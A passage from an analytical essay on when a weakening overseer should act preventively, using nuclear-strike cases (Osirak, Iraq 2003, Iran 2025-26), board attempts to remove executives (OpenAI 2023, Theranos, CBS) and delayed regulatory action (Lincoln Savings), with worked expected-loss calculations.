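On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. The raid itself killed few people compared with a war. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, puts the dead at ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian. Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, said afterwards that without the raid Saddam Hussein "would have produced his three, four, five bombs".

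Begin had two deadlines for bombing the reactor. Bombing it once it was running could spread radioactive material, so Israel had to strike before the operators started it up. He also faced an election on 30 June and doubted that his opponent, Shimon Peres, would order the raid. The start-up was a deadline for any Israeli government, but the election was a deadline only for Begin. A leader who expects a successor to decide differently may mistake the end of their own term for the end of the country's power to act.

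The evidence of a weapons programme was weaker than the evidence about the deadline. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, was inspecting the reactor, and French technicians worked there. Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs. Waiting would have kept inspectors and foreign staff on the site, though Israel had reason to doubt that they would catch everything.

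Opinions differ most on what the raid achieved. Richard Betts, in *The Osirak Fallacy* (2006), finds no evidence that it delayed Iraq's weapons programme and suggests that it may have sped it up. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, concludes from new Iraqi sources that the attack set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq to take a slower and harder technical route. The study adds that ten years later, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon. The official American investigation after the 2003 war, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005), also concluded that the loss of the reactor pushed Iraq towards secret uranium enrichment.

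Nobody can show what Saddam Hussein would have done with a working reactor, so the raid may still have prevented an earlier bomb. But Braut-Hegghammer's account fits the later record better than Begin's. Iraq's secret programme became known only after the 1991 Gulf War, which was fought over Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and was unrelated to the raid. Without that war, an Iraqi bomb might have taken Israel by surprise.

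Both effects raise the break-even belief. Suppose that a strike averts only half of the 100, because the target rebuilds in secret, and that a target with no weapons programme has a 30% chance of starting one in response. If it does, the loss is 100. The expected loss from striking is then

40 + 50p + 30(1 − p)

and the break-even belief rises from 0.40 to about 0.88. A state that expects a raid to anger its target more than it disables it therefore needs very strong evidence, even if this is its last chance to strike.

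### Iraq in 2003

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. Experts also disagreed about whether Iraq's purchase of aluminium tubes, a central piece of evidence, was for enriching uranium or for ordinary rockets. The United States invaded in March 2003, and its investigators later found that Iraq had abandoned its nuclear programme in 1991. The war and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 Iraqis and about 4,500 American soldiers.

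*Known Unknowns*, by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, uses a model of war under uncertainty to explain how a state could attack over a programme that did not exist. Kocher sets out the argument in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*. Shifts in power that are large and fast enough to cause a war nearly always come from a decision to arm rather than from uneven economic growth. Arming takes years, so a stronger rival that can see the programme can strike before the weapons are ready, and the weaker state, knowing this, does not start. A preventive war therefore requires some uncertainty about whether the weaker state is arming. Under Powell's condition, by contrast, two sides with no secrets can still fight.

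Deterrence can depend heavily on the chance of detection, as a rough example shows. Suppose that a state would gain 20 from getting a weapon and lose 80 if attacked, and that its rival attacks only if it detects a programme. If the chance of detection is d, the state expects to gain from arming only when 20(1 − d) is greater than 80d, so any chance above 0.20 is enough to deter it.

The chance of detecting a programme also determines how much a rival should be reassured by finding nothing. Suppose the rival starts with a belief of 0.50 that a programme exists and never gets false alarms. If it would detect half of all programmes, finding nothing should lower its belief to 0.33. If it would detect only one in ten, its belief should fall only to 0.47, still above the break-even belief of 0.40. A state with poor intelligence and no prospect of improving it can therefore end up attacking a country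 that has no programme.

Political scientist David Lake, whose own account of the war Debs and Monteiro had challenged, replied on the blog Duck of Minerva. He asked where the uncertainty was, since almost all observers, including everyone in the administration, were convinced that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. This is a problem for the model as an account of how officials reasoned. It also matters for timing, because an official who is already certain sees no value in waiting for evidence.

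UN inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002 and were gathering evidence. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that three months of inspections had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Hans Blix, who led the inspections for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, said the remaining work would take months. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

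An official who began with a belief of 0.90 and treated the inspectors' findings as a single all-clear from a signal that is 80% accurate should have lowered that belief to 0.69. A second all-clear would have lowered it to 0.36, below break-even. With the losses in the worked example, an official at 0.69 should wait for the second signal if the chance of still being able to act afterward is at least 95%.

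American power over Iraq was not slipping that fast. Support for sanctions was weakening, but Iraq's army was much weaker than in 1991. The urgent deadline came from the invasion force, which the United States could not keep in the Gulf indefinitely and did not want to send into battle in the summer heat. Withdrawing it could have weakened the inspections, since the threat of invasion was a large part of why Iraq had let the inspectors back in. But the United States had created the deadline and could have extended it, at some expense, by rotating troops. Many officials instead took the inspectors' failure to find weapons as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding them. Iraq had deceived inspectors before, so some doubt was reasonable, but inspections could not correct a mistaken belief if officials dismissed every negative finding.

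### Iran since June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel began a twelve-day bombing campaign against Iran, and on 22 June the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordo, Natanz and Isfahan. Israeli leaders said Iran could build a bomb within months. In March, American intelligence agencies had told Congress that Iran was not building one. Both statements could be true, since Iran had a large stock of highly enriched uranium and could have decided to use it for a bomb.

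The window for striking Iran was closing mostly because bombing was likely to become less effective. Israeli raids in October 2024 had damaged Iran's air defences, which Iran could repair, and Iran was moving nuclear work deeper underground. These were good reasons to expect a later strike to achieve less, but they were not evidence that Iran had decided to build a weapon.

Waiting would have brought some evidence almost immediately. On 12 June Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency planned to inspect it on 13 June, the day the bombing started, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). One visit would not have revealed Iran's intentions, and Israel could fairly have treated the announcement as a warning. But in November 2026 the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether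 it held nuclear material.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be operating, as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. A leaked American military assessment first put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon's early estimate was about two years. Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since the strikes. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, on 13 June 2025. The agency cannot establish how much there is now or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

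On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, on a much larger scale, and killed Iran's supreme leader. President Trump's aims ranged from destroying Iran's ballistic missiles to ensuring that it could never have a nuclear weapon (Sullivan, *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*, 2026). By August, officials and nuclear experts thought the campaign had slowed the programme significantly but not ended it (Ynet, *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*, 2026). The Institute for Science and International Security, an independent research group, estimated that 265 to 287 kilograms of the uranium may be buried at Isfahan, with up to 80 more at Fordo and the rest at Natanz. American intelligence agencies reportedly believe Iran can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening. If Iran enriched all the uranium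 further, it would have enough material for up to ten bombs.

The attacks have not made Iran more willing to compromise either. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026) reports that American analysts concluded in July that continued strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's position. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) suggests that Iran may have a growing reason to build a weapon. Iran has no known bomb, so the strikes may still achieve their main purpose. But the war is still going on, and it has killed thousands of people and caused the largest disruption to oil supplies on record.

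The first strikes also made the second round easier to justify because they ended inspections. Suppose an overseer with secure authority could expect an 80% signal before it struck but only a 60% signal afterwards. Its bar for striking again would be 0.50 instead of 0.73. An overseer that destroys its source of evidence can keep acting on weaker and weaker grounds, with each step looking reasonable given what it knows at the time. An assessment of the first strike should therefore count the loss of inspections as a harm.

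### Strikes that states carried out and strikes they called off

Four famous cases are not a fair sample of such decisions. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not generally deter states from attacking. States were more likely to strike when they thought the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways.

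A history of violent conflict between the two states was a strong predictor. A later team reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate, 2.845 (standard error 1.006), according to *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications. The rerun confirms the calculation but does not test the finding on new cases.

Whether attacks work is harder to measure. The two researchers also studied 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly, and wartime attacks delayed it less because bombs missed or attackers didn't know where the important sites were. The attacks that worked came well before the target was close to a weapon, which is also when international law gives them the least support. An overseer that follows Webster's test will therefore tend to strike too late to achieve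 much.

This finding rests on very few cases. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counts only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria. The Syrian raid supports acting early better than the Iraqi one does. In 2007 Israel destroyed an unfinished reactor at al-Kibar, few governments complained, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt it. But Syria had one vital site and relied on North Korean help, so the raid is a poor guide to what bombing can do against a large programme with its own experts.

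Fuhrmann and Kreps made that point about Iran in 2012. They expected an attack to achieve little because Iran had spread out its facilities, might be hiding others and could rebuild without foreign help. They also thought an attack was less likely than the news coverage implied, because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. That changed in 2024, when the two countries exchanged direct strikes, a year before the bombing began. The attack therefore fits their theory, even though they had thought it unlikely. Their doubts about how much an attack would achieve have held up well so far.

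Fuhrmann's survey also describes strikes that states planned or debated and then dropped. The table adds what became of the targets.

| Target | State that considered striking | When | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | United States | Early 1960s | China tested a bomb in 1964 |
| Israel | Egypt | 1967 | Israel built an arsenal it does not acknowledge |
| South Africa | Soviet Union | 1970s | South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them |
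| Pakistan | India | 1982–87 | Pakistan tested bombs in 1998 |
| North Korea | United States | 1994 | A deal froze its plutonium programme for some years; it tested a bomb in 2006 |

All five targets got the bomb, so the states that feared this were right, and their chance to prevent it did pass. But none of the five has used a nuclear weapon in war, and the states that held back avoided conflicts that might have been very destructive. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant but called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann thinks the raid would quite possibly have led to war. Fear of condemnation was one of India's reasons for holding back, so it can matter in a particular case even if it has little effect on average.

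The absence of nuclear war is weaker evidence for waiting than it looks. The five countries have had nuclear weapons for a combined total of roughly 180 years. If each had a 0.5% chance of using one in any given year, there would still be a 41% chance that none of them would have done so.

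## What happened when boards tried to remove executives they were losing control of?

A board can usually dismiss its chief executive by a simple majority vote. When it can't remove an executive, the reason is usually who sits on the board, who can replace the directors, or who would leave with the executive.

### How executives gain control of their boards

When a director leaves, the remaining directors and the chief executive settle, openly or tacitly, who gets the seat. Hermalin and Weisbach (1998) model this as a negotiation in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*. The chief executive's bargaining power depends on how much better they look than any likely successor, and the directors revise that judgment as results come in. A run of good years therefore lets a chief executive hold out for less independent directors, who will have to judge the chief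 executive's performance if results later turn bad.

*Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) measures how far this has gone by the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office, which it calls co-option. Co-option averaged 47% in its sample of about 1,500 large American companies between 1996 and 2010. The average board had about ten members. If such a board replaces one original director a year, co-opted directors are a majority after six years, which was also the median time chief executives had been in office.

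At the average level of co-option, 47%, a chief executive was much more likely to lose the job after the company's shares had lagged the market. At 79%, one standard deviation higher, that link was almost two-thirds weaker, and on a fully co-opted board it nearly vanished. The share of directors who were independent in the usual legal sense made no clear difference.

These estimates have some weaknesses. Companies rarely admit to a dismissal, so Coles and colleagues counted every departure before the age of 60 as forced. Long-serving chief executives tend to have both more co-opted boards and longer records, and even a fully independent board should give one bad year less weight when it follows ten good ones. When the researchers removed the effect of time in office, the result was in the same direction but statistically weaker.

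A 2002 change in stock-exchange rules made a better test possible. Companies without a majority of independent directors had to appoint new ones, who necessarily joined after the chief executive. This raised co-option for reasons largely unrelated to the executive's performance, and the main findings largely held up. The reform may therefore have made some boards more lenient, although it was meant to make them tougher.

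Miah and Hasan (2025), in *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions*, argue that co-opted boards also protect chief executives from the discipline that a hostile buyer might impose. But shielding managers may have benefits. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* links co-opted directors to more innovation, and attributes this to managers being able to take more risks when they worry less about their jobs.

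Founders can gain control much faster by issuing themselves shares with extra votes. A founder who owns 10% of a company has 53% of the votes if each of their shares carries ten votes and every other share carries one. The founder can then replace any board that tries to dismiss them.

### OpenAI's board waits for a majority

OpenAI was a nonprofit whose board controlled a fast-growing commercial company. The directors' duty was to make sure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and investors had no vote. By the co-option measure, the board was unusually independent, because only one of its six directors in November 2023, Helen Toner, had joined after Sam Altman became chief executive in 2019. Loeber infers in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* that a departing director chose her as his replacement.

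Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, gave a sworn deposition on 1 October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but would not call it planning, because it had not been feasible. He had been waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam".

That majority existed because three of the nine people on the board at the start of 2023, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, resigned during the year. The four directors who eventually voted Altman out would have been a minority on the original board, but they were a majority of the remaining six. Altman helped bring this about by insisting on Hoffman's departure, according to Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023), though Hoffman publicly attributed it to a possible conflict of interest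 with his own AI company.

The majority could easily have disappeared again. The directors had been arguing for more than a year about who should fill the empty seats, according to a New York Times report discussed by the programmer Simon Willison. In 2021, according to the same report, a group of researchers tried unsuccessfully to get the board to push Altman out, then left to found the rival company Anthropic. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever testified that he had discussed with Altman asking her to leave the board, and had at one point supported the idea. If an ally of Altman had taken her seat, the vote would have been tied three to three.

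The other three directors in the eventual majority were Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, none of whom worked for the company. They asked Sutskever for evidence, and he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it in a form that would disappear after they read it. He did not show it to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about removing him, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

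Most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever testified that he believed her and did not check her accounts with the other people named in the memo, because it "didn't occur" to him. Several stories from one witness are weaker evidence than as many from separate witnesses. Reports from two independent witnesses, each 80% reliable, should raise a belief from 0.50 to 0.94. If the second report only repeats the first, the belief should rise only to 0.80.

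But the directors also had experiences of their own. Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). McCauley described resistance to oversight and repeated crises, and said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). If those doubts were justified, the directors would have learned little by waiting for Altman's own reports.

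### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November 2023, the four directors dismissed Altman and removed his ally Greg Brockman, the company's president, from the board. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. In a memo to staff quoted by Fortune (2023), the chief operating officer blamed a "breakdown in communication between Sam and the board" but also did not explain what had happened.

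Altman's supporters responded quickly to his removal. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Senior executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. Meanwhile, the directors briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken charge, but the two sides reached no agreement.

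By Monday evening more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Confidence in Altman was not the only reason to sign. Many employees had money at stake, since a planned sale of their shares valued the company at about $86 billion. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, later testified that she signed because she expected the staff to end up at Microsoft otherwise, and thought Microsoft would care even less about safety.

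Sutskever signed too, and later testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). The other three directors still had a majority without him, because Altman and Brockman were no longer on the board. They could have outvoted Sutskever, but on 21 November they agreed to take Altman back.

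Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, also joined. Altman told staff that OpenAI had not lost a single employee or customer, in a message that OpenAI published. The departing directors did get something in return. Altman stayed off the board at first, and the company promised an independent review. He regained his seat in March 2024, when three more directors joined. By then, five of the seven directors had arrived after he first became chief executive, so co-option had risen from 17% to 71%. (The measure counts Taylor and Summers as co-opted, although the old board had agreed to them.)

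### Altman's side, the review and the trial

Altman denies that he was dishonest. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, he called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Taylor testified that Altman had been forthright with him and the other directors, and that the company had grown beyond his expectations.

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had described its reasons accurately and acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, not from concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted on a shortened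 timetable, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond.

The review had far better access to documents than the old board did. But the directors who commissioned it got their seats through the settlement that brought Altman back, and the company did not publish the full report. Even if his conduct did not require dismissal, as the review found, dismissing him may still have been a reasonable choice.

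The trial produced more testimony but no ruling on that question. Musk claimed that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, and the dismissal came up as evidence about Altman's character. Sutskever told the court that he had spent about a year gathering proof (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). Murati testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). Many witnesses had interests in the outcome. Musk runs a competing AI company, and Sutskever holds a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion.

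On 18 May an advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Goldman (2026) notes in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury did not rule on the merits. Musk said he would appeal.

### Why the dismissal did not hold

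OpenAI's board may have acted too late against Altman, though it may never have had a good moment to act. The company was much easier to govern before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when it had fewer staff, less valuable shares and a smaller role in Microsoft's plans, but the directors who wanted Altman gone did not have the votes then. They gained a majority during 2023, while the company was becoming harder to control. The earliest they could have acted was that summer, soon after the last board resignation, and there is no strong reason to think the staff would have reacted differently then.

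The WilmerHale review found that OpenAI's board rushed Altman's removal. Sutskever agreed in his deposition and attributed the haste to the board's inexperience. At the trial he added that the directors had received poor legal advice, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. The directors had a reason to hurry, because Altman might have found out and acted first. But a few more weeks could have given them better evidence, a successor the staff would accept and a chance to win over Microsoft.

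The losses from the worked example show how much such preparation can help. Suppose the directors put the probability of a real threat at 0.90, but a dismissal today has only an even chance of lasting. Intervening loses 40 whether or not it succeeds, and if it fails, the threat remains. The average loss from dismissing the executive now is therefore 40 + 0.5 × 90, or 85, only slightly less than the 90 from doing nothing. If a month of preparation would raise the chance of success to 90%, the average loss would fall to 49. Even with a 30% chance that the executive finds out and strips the directors of their power during that month, it would be only about 61. With these numbers, preparing is better than acting at once unless the chance of discovery is above 88%.

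A low chance of success also raises the break-even belief. If h is the chance that a dismissal will last, the break-even belief is 0.40/h. That is 0.44 when h is 0.9 and 0.80 when h is 0.5. If h is below 0.4, even certainty about the threat would not justify the attempt. A weakening overseer therefore has a reason to act soon only if it is still strong enough to succeed.

The lack of public evidence hurt the board too. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he "never got clarity" about what Altman had failed to disclose, and called the dismissal "amateur city". The directors had 52 pages of allegations but gave the staff one vague sentence. Publishing more would probably have exposed Murati, whom they had just made interim chief executive, and might have led to a defamation suit. A fuller account also might not have persuaded many employees, given what they stood to lose.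 But the employees had to decide within a weekend whom to follow, and they needed some reason to side with the board.

The best explanation of these events is that the board had formal authority but not enough real authority. It kept a voting majority to the end but gave in because the employees could move to Microsoft and take most of what made OpenAI valuable with them. The directors seem not to have foreseen this. WilmerHale found that they did not expect the dismissal to destabilise the company, and Sutskever said he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way". The board's haste and silence weakened its position further, but better preparation might not have saved it. Microsoft was an investor with no seat on the board, yet Nadella and his colleagues discussed 14 possible directors for a new board under a reinstated Altman and vetoed at least two of them. Nadella described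 this as making suggestions.

The directors may or may not have been right about Altman, even if they misjudged their own power.

### Theranos gives its founder another chance

The board of Theranos, a blood-testing start-up, had much more real authority when it considered removing its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, in 2008. According to the journalist John Carreyrou's *Bad Blood* (2018), the head of sales and the company's lawyer warned a director that Holmes's revenue forecasts bore little relation to the deals she had made. Four directors met and decided to replace her, with the chairman running the company until they found a successor. They then called her in, and over about two hours Holmes, who was 24, admitted mistakes, promised to change and talked them out of it. She soon got rid of the two executives who had warned the director.

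The directors never had as good an opportunity to remove Holmes again. In December 2013 she received 100 votes for each of her shares, which gave her over 99% of the votes. Theranos had begun testing patients in Walgreens pharmacies that autumn, with technology that did not work as she claimed. The Wall Street Journal exposed the problems in 2015, and the company later voided or corrected nearly a million test results. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

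It is not clear that the board should have removed Holmes in 2008. The directors had evidence of inflated forecasts but not of harm to patients, and many young founders exaggerate their sales. Replacing her then would have been much less disruptive, though, because the company was small and she was not yet famous.

The directors can be faulted more confidently for how they waited. Their authority was secure for the time being, which by the earlier calculations is a strong reason to gather evidence before acting. They could have called the supposed customers, had someone independent test the device and protected the two executives who were willing to speak. Instead they gave up most of the value of waiting by accepting a promise from the person under suspicion and letting her dismiss their sources.

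### CBS directors challenge their controlling shareholder

The board of the broadcaster CBS tried to act before it lost its power. Shari Redstone's family company, National Amusements, owned about 10% of CBS's shares but held nearly 80% of the votes, so it could replace the directors at any time. Redstone wanted CBS to merge with Viacom, which her family also controlled, but a committee of independent directors thought the merger would hurt the other shareholders. The board could not dismiss Redstone because she was not an executive, so the directors tried to reduce her voting power.

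On 14 May 2018, the CBS directors sued in Delaware, where the company was incorporated, and called a board meeting for 17 May. They planned to vote on giving new voting shares to every shareholder, which would have cut National Amusements' share of the votes to about 17%. They asked the court to stop Redstone from replacing them or changing the bylaws before they could meet. Redstone learned of their plan from this request. On 16 May, before the judge had ruled, National Amusements changed the bylaws so that such a plan would need the support of 90% of the directors.

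The judge, Andre Bouchard, turned the directors down the next day. He thought their claims were plausible enough to pursue, but also that a controlling shareholder is normally entitled to protect its control, and that the court could still review anything harmful Redstone did later. The directors voted 11 to 3 for the plan and left its validity for the courts to decide. The two sides settled in September, before the courts ruled on it, and the board dropped the plan. Several directors left, as did the chief executive, Leslie Moonves, who had supported the lawsuit and was facing allegations of sexual misconduct, which he denied. National Amusements agreed not to propose a merger for two years, but CBS and Viacom agreed to merge in August 2019.

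The directors were right that their authority was fragile, but they acted before Redstone had done what they feared. National Amusements said it did not intend to force through a merger that the two boards opposed. Bouchard's ruling resembles the traditional rule on preventive war, under which the weaker side must also wait for a hostile act. Requiring that wait is easier to defend in a company than in war, because a court can order compensation or reverse a transaction afterwards.

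OpenAI's directors kept their plan secret, which protected the vote but left them without allies when they announced the decision. The CBS directors went to court openly, which gave Redstone time to respond. A board that needs outside help to keep its decision from being reversed may have to give up surprise to get that help, so it should decide beforehand which it needs more.

### Do boards usually dismiss too late?

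In *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010), the economist Lucian Taylor modeled how a board learns about its chief executive's ability from each year's profits and other information. In the model, the directors should dismiss the executive once they expect a replacement to be better by enough to outweigh the cost of a change.

Taylor then asked how large that cost would have to be to explain why American boards dismissed only about 2% of chief executives a year. The average board would have to behave as if a dismissal cost shareholders at least $200 million. Taylor attributes most of this figure to entrenchment, meaning the directors' own reluctance to act, and estimates that removing the perceived cost would raise shareholder value by about 3%.

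This is good evidence that boards tend to wait too long, but the reluctance is inferred from the model, not observed. If dismissals do damage that the model misses, such as losing staff who would follow the executive out, some justified caution could look like entrenchment. The 2% figure may also be too low. In *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover* (2021), Dirk Jenter and Katharina Lewellen ignored the official reasons for departures and estimated that 38% to 55% of all departures would not have happened if the company had performed well. That is far more than earlier studies had classed as forced, so boards remove many more executives than they admit to. Even so, they found that directors seem to learn slowly about an executive's ability.

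Some boards dismiss a chief executive before the company's shares have done badly. Mine Ertugrul and Karthik Krishnan studied such dismissals in *Can CEO Dismissals Be Proactive?* (2011). It is harder to tell whether acting early leads to better results. A company that dismisses its chief executive after a collapse starts from a worse position than one that acts beforehand, so a simple comparison of their later results would favour early action even if the timing made no difference. Boards that act early may also be better informed or have a stronger successor ready, in which case other boards could not expect the same results from copying their timing.

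These studies suggest that a typical board should act sooner than it does, but they mostly cover established, listed companies, where a dismissed chief executive can rarely take most of the workforce along. A board in OpenAI's position first has to ask whether the dismissal would last.

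## When have regulators acted too late, and when has acting cost them their powers?

A legislature can take away the powers it gives a regulator, and regulated companies usually have allies there. An agency that delays may let the damage grow until closing or breaking up a company achieves little, but one that acts before the harm is obvious may lose its power to act.

### Lincoln Savings, 1986–89

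Lincoln Savings and Loan was a California thrift, a kind of bank that traditionally lends its deposits to home buyers. In 1984 Charles Keating's property company, American Continental, bought it and began putting depositors' money into land, shares and high-risk bonds. The federal government insured the deposits, so American Continental would gain if the investments did well, but the public would bear most of the loss if they failed.

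According to a chronology in the Los Angeles Times' *Gonzalez Rips Regulators Over Lincoln S&L*, examiners from Lincoln Savings and Loan's regional regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank of San Francisco, found losses of $135 million in March 1986, partly from false profits on loans. In May 1987 the regional regulators recommended that the government take over the thrift.

Keating had already gone to Congress for help. In April 1987 five senators met the San Francisco regulators at Lincoln's request. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that all five had received large campaign contributions from American Continental's officers and employees. That summer Danny Wall became chairman of the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, the national regulator in Washington. Wall barred the San Francisco office from acting against Lincoln, and in 1988 the board took over the thrift's supervision and ordered a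 new examination. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Seidman Says Wall Erred by Meeting With Lincoln Chief*, William Seidman, who ran the agency that insured commercial banks, had told Wall that bypassing the regional office was a "very, very bad precedent".

The new examination took seven months. In December 1988 it also found that Lincoln had too little capital, though the company said the examiners had miscalculated. Regulators seized Lincoln on 14 April 1989, a day after American Continental filed for bankruptcy and almost two years after the San Francisco office had recommended a seizure.

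Lincoln was still solvent on paper that April. By August regulators estimated the shortfall in its accounts at $631 million, and by October estimates of the clean-up cost reached $2 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times. A data site's page, *Lincoln Savings & Loan Failed 1989*, gives a later official estimate of $3.1 billion. Depositors got their money back, but more than 20,000 customers had bought American Continental's uninsured bonds, many of them in Lincoln's own branches, and the bankruptcy wiped out most of the bonds' value.

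The delay in seizing Lincoln caused only part of the public's loss, because Lincoln was in trouble before May 1987 and closing it then would also have cost the public money. Henry Gonzalez, chairman of the House Banking Committee, blamed the delay for the whole loss when he called the refusal to seize Lincoln a "$2 billion mistake". The harm to bondholders is clearer, because American Continental went on selling bonds after the regional office had made its recommendation.

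Whether a second examination was a sensible precaution depends on how reliable the San Francisco examiners were. Suppose Wall initially put the probability that Lincoln was failing at 0.50. If the examiners were 80% reliable, their findings should have raised that probability to 0.80. Even an all-clear from an equally reliable second team would then not have changed the decision, given the losses in the worked example. If Wall thought the first team was only 60% reliable, its findings should have raised the probability only to 0.60, and a second opinion could have been worth having. But much of the criticism of the San Francisco office came from Lincoln's managers, who had lobbied for the transfer to Washington.

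The Bank Board was also short of money. Closing a thrift meant repaying its depositors, and the fund that insured thrifts was insolvent. Officials put off closures across the industry, hoping that lower interest rates would help weak thrifts recover. The board had the formal authority to close every thrift in Lincoln's condition, but it couldn't have afforded to.

### What would earlier closures have saved?

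Thrifts that regulators closed between 1980 and 1988 had been insolvent for about 18 months on average. In *When time is not on our side*, Cole and White (2017) estimated the cost of similar delays at the 433 commercial banks that American regulators closed between 2007 and 2014.

A bank's official capital often lags behind its real condition, because managers can be slow to write down loans that borrowers have stopped repaying. American law requires regulators to close banks whose capital falls below 2% by the official measure. Cole and White calculated when each failed bank would have fallen below 2% on alternative ratios that take more account of bad loans. On average, the banks crossed that threshold 12 to 18 months before regulators closed them, according to a summary by Florida Atlantic University, where Cole teaches. Closing them then could have saved as much as $18.5 billion, or 37%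 of the $49.8 billion that the closures were expected to cost the deposit insurer.

This is a much better estimate of the harm from delay than Gonzalez's, because it subtracts what the failures would have cost anyway. By the same figures, at least 63% of the loss would have occurred even with earlier closure. But the saving covers only banks that eventually failed. A rule that closed every bank below the line would also have closed some that were going to recover, and the losses from those closures must be subtracted from the saving. The saving averages about $43 million per failed bank. If closing a bank that would have recovered also did $43 million of damage, the losses would cancel the saving once the rule closed as many of those banks as failing ones.

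Regulators also have their own reasons to delay. Closing a bank can suggest that its supervisors missed something, and it can upset politicians whose constituents work or borrow there. If the bank recovers, nobody blames the supervisor for waiting.

### The futures regulator asks a question

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of wheat. Futures are derivatives that trade on public exchanges, but banks and large companies also make private deals, called over-the-counter derivatives. One example is the interest-rate swap, in which one side typically pays a fixed rate and the other a variable one. By 1998 the private market was enormous, and no single regulator could see all of it.

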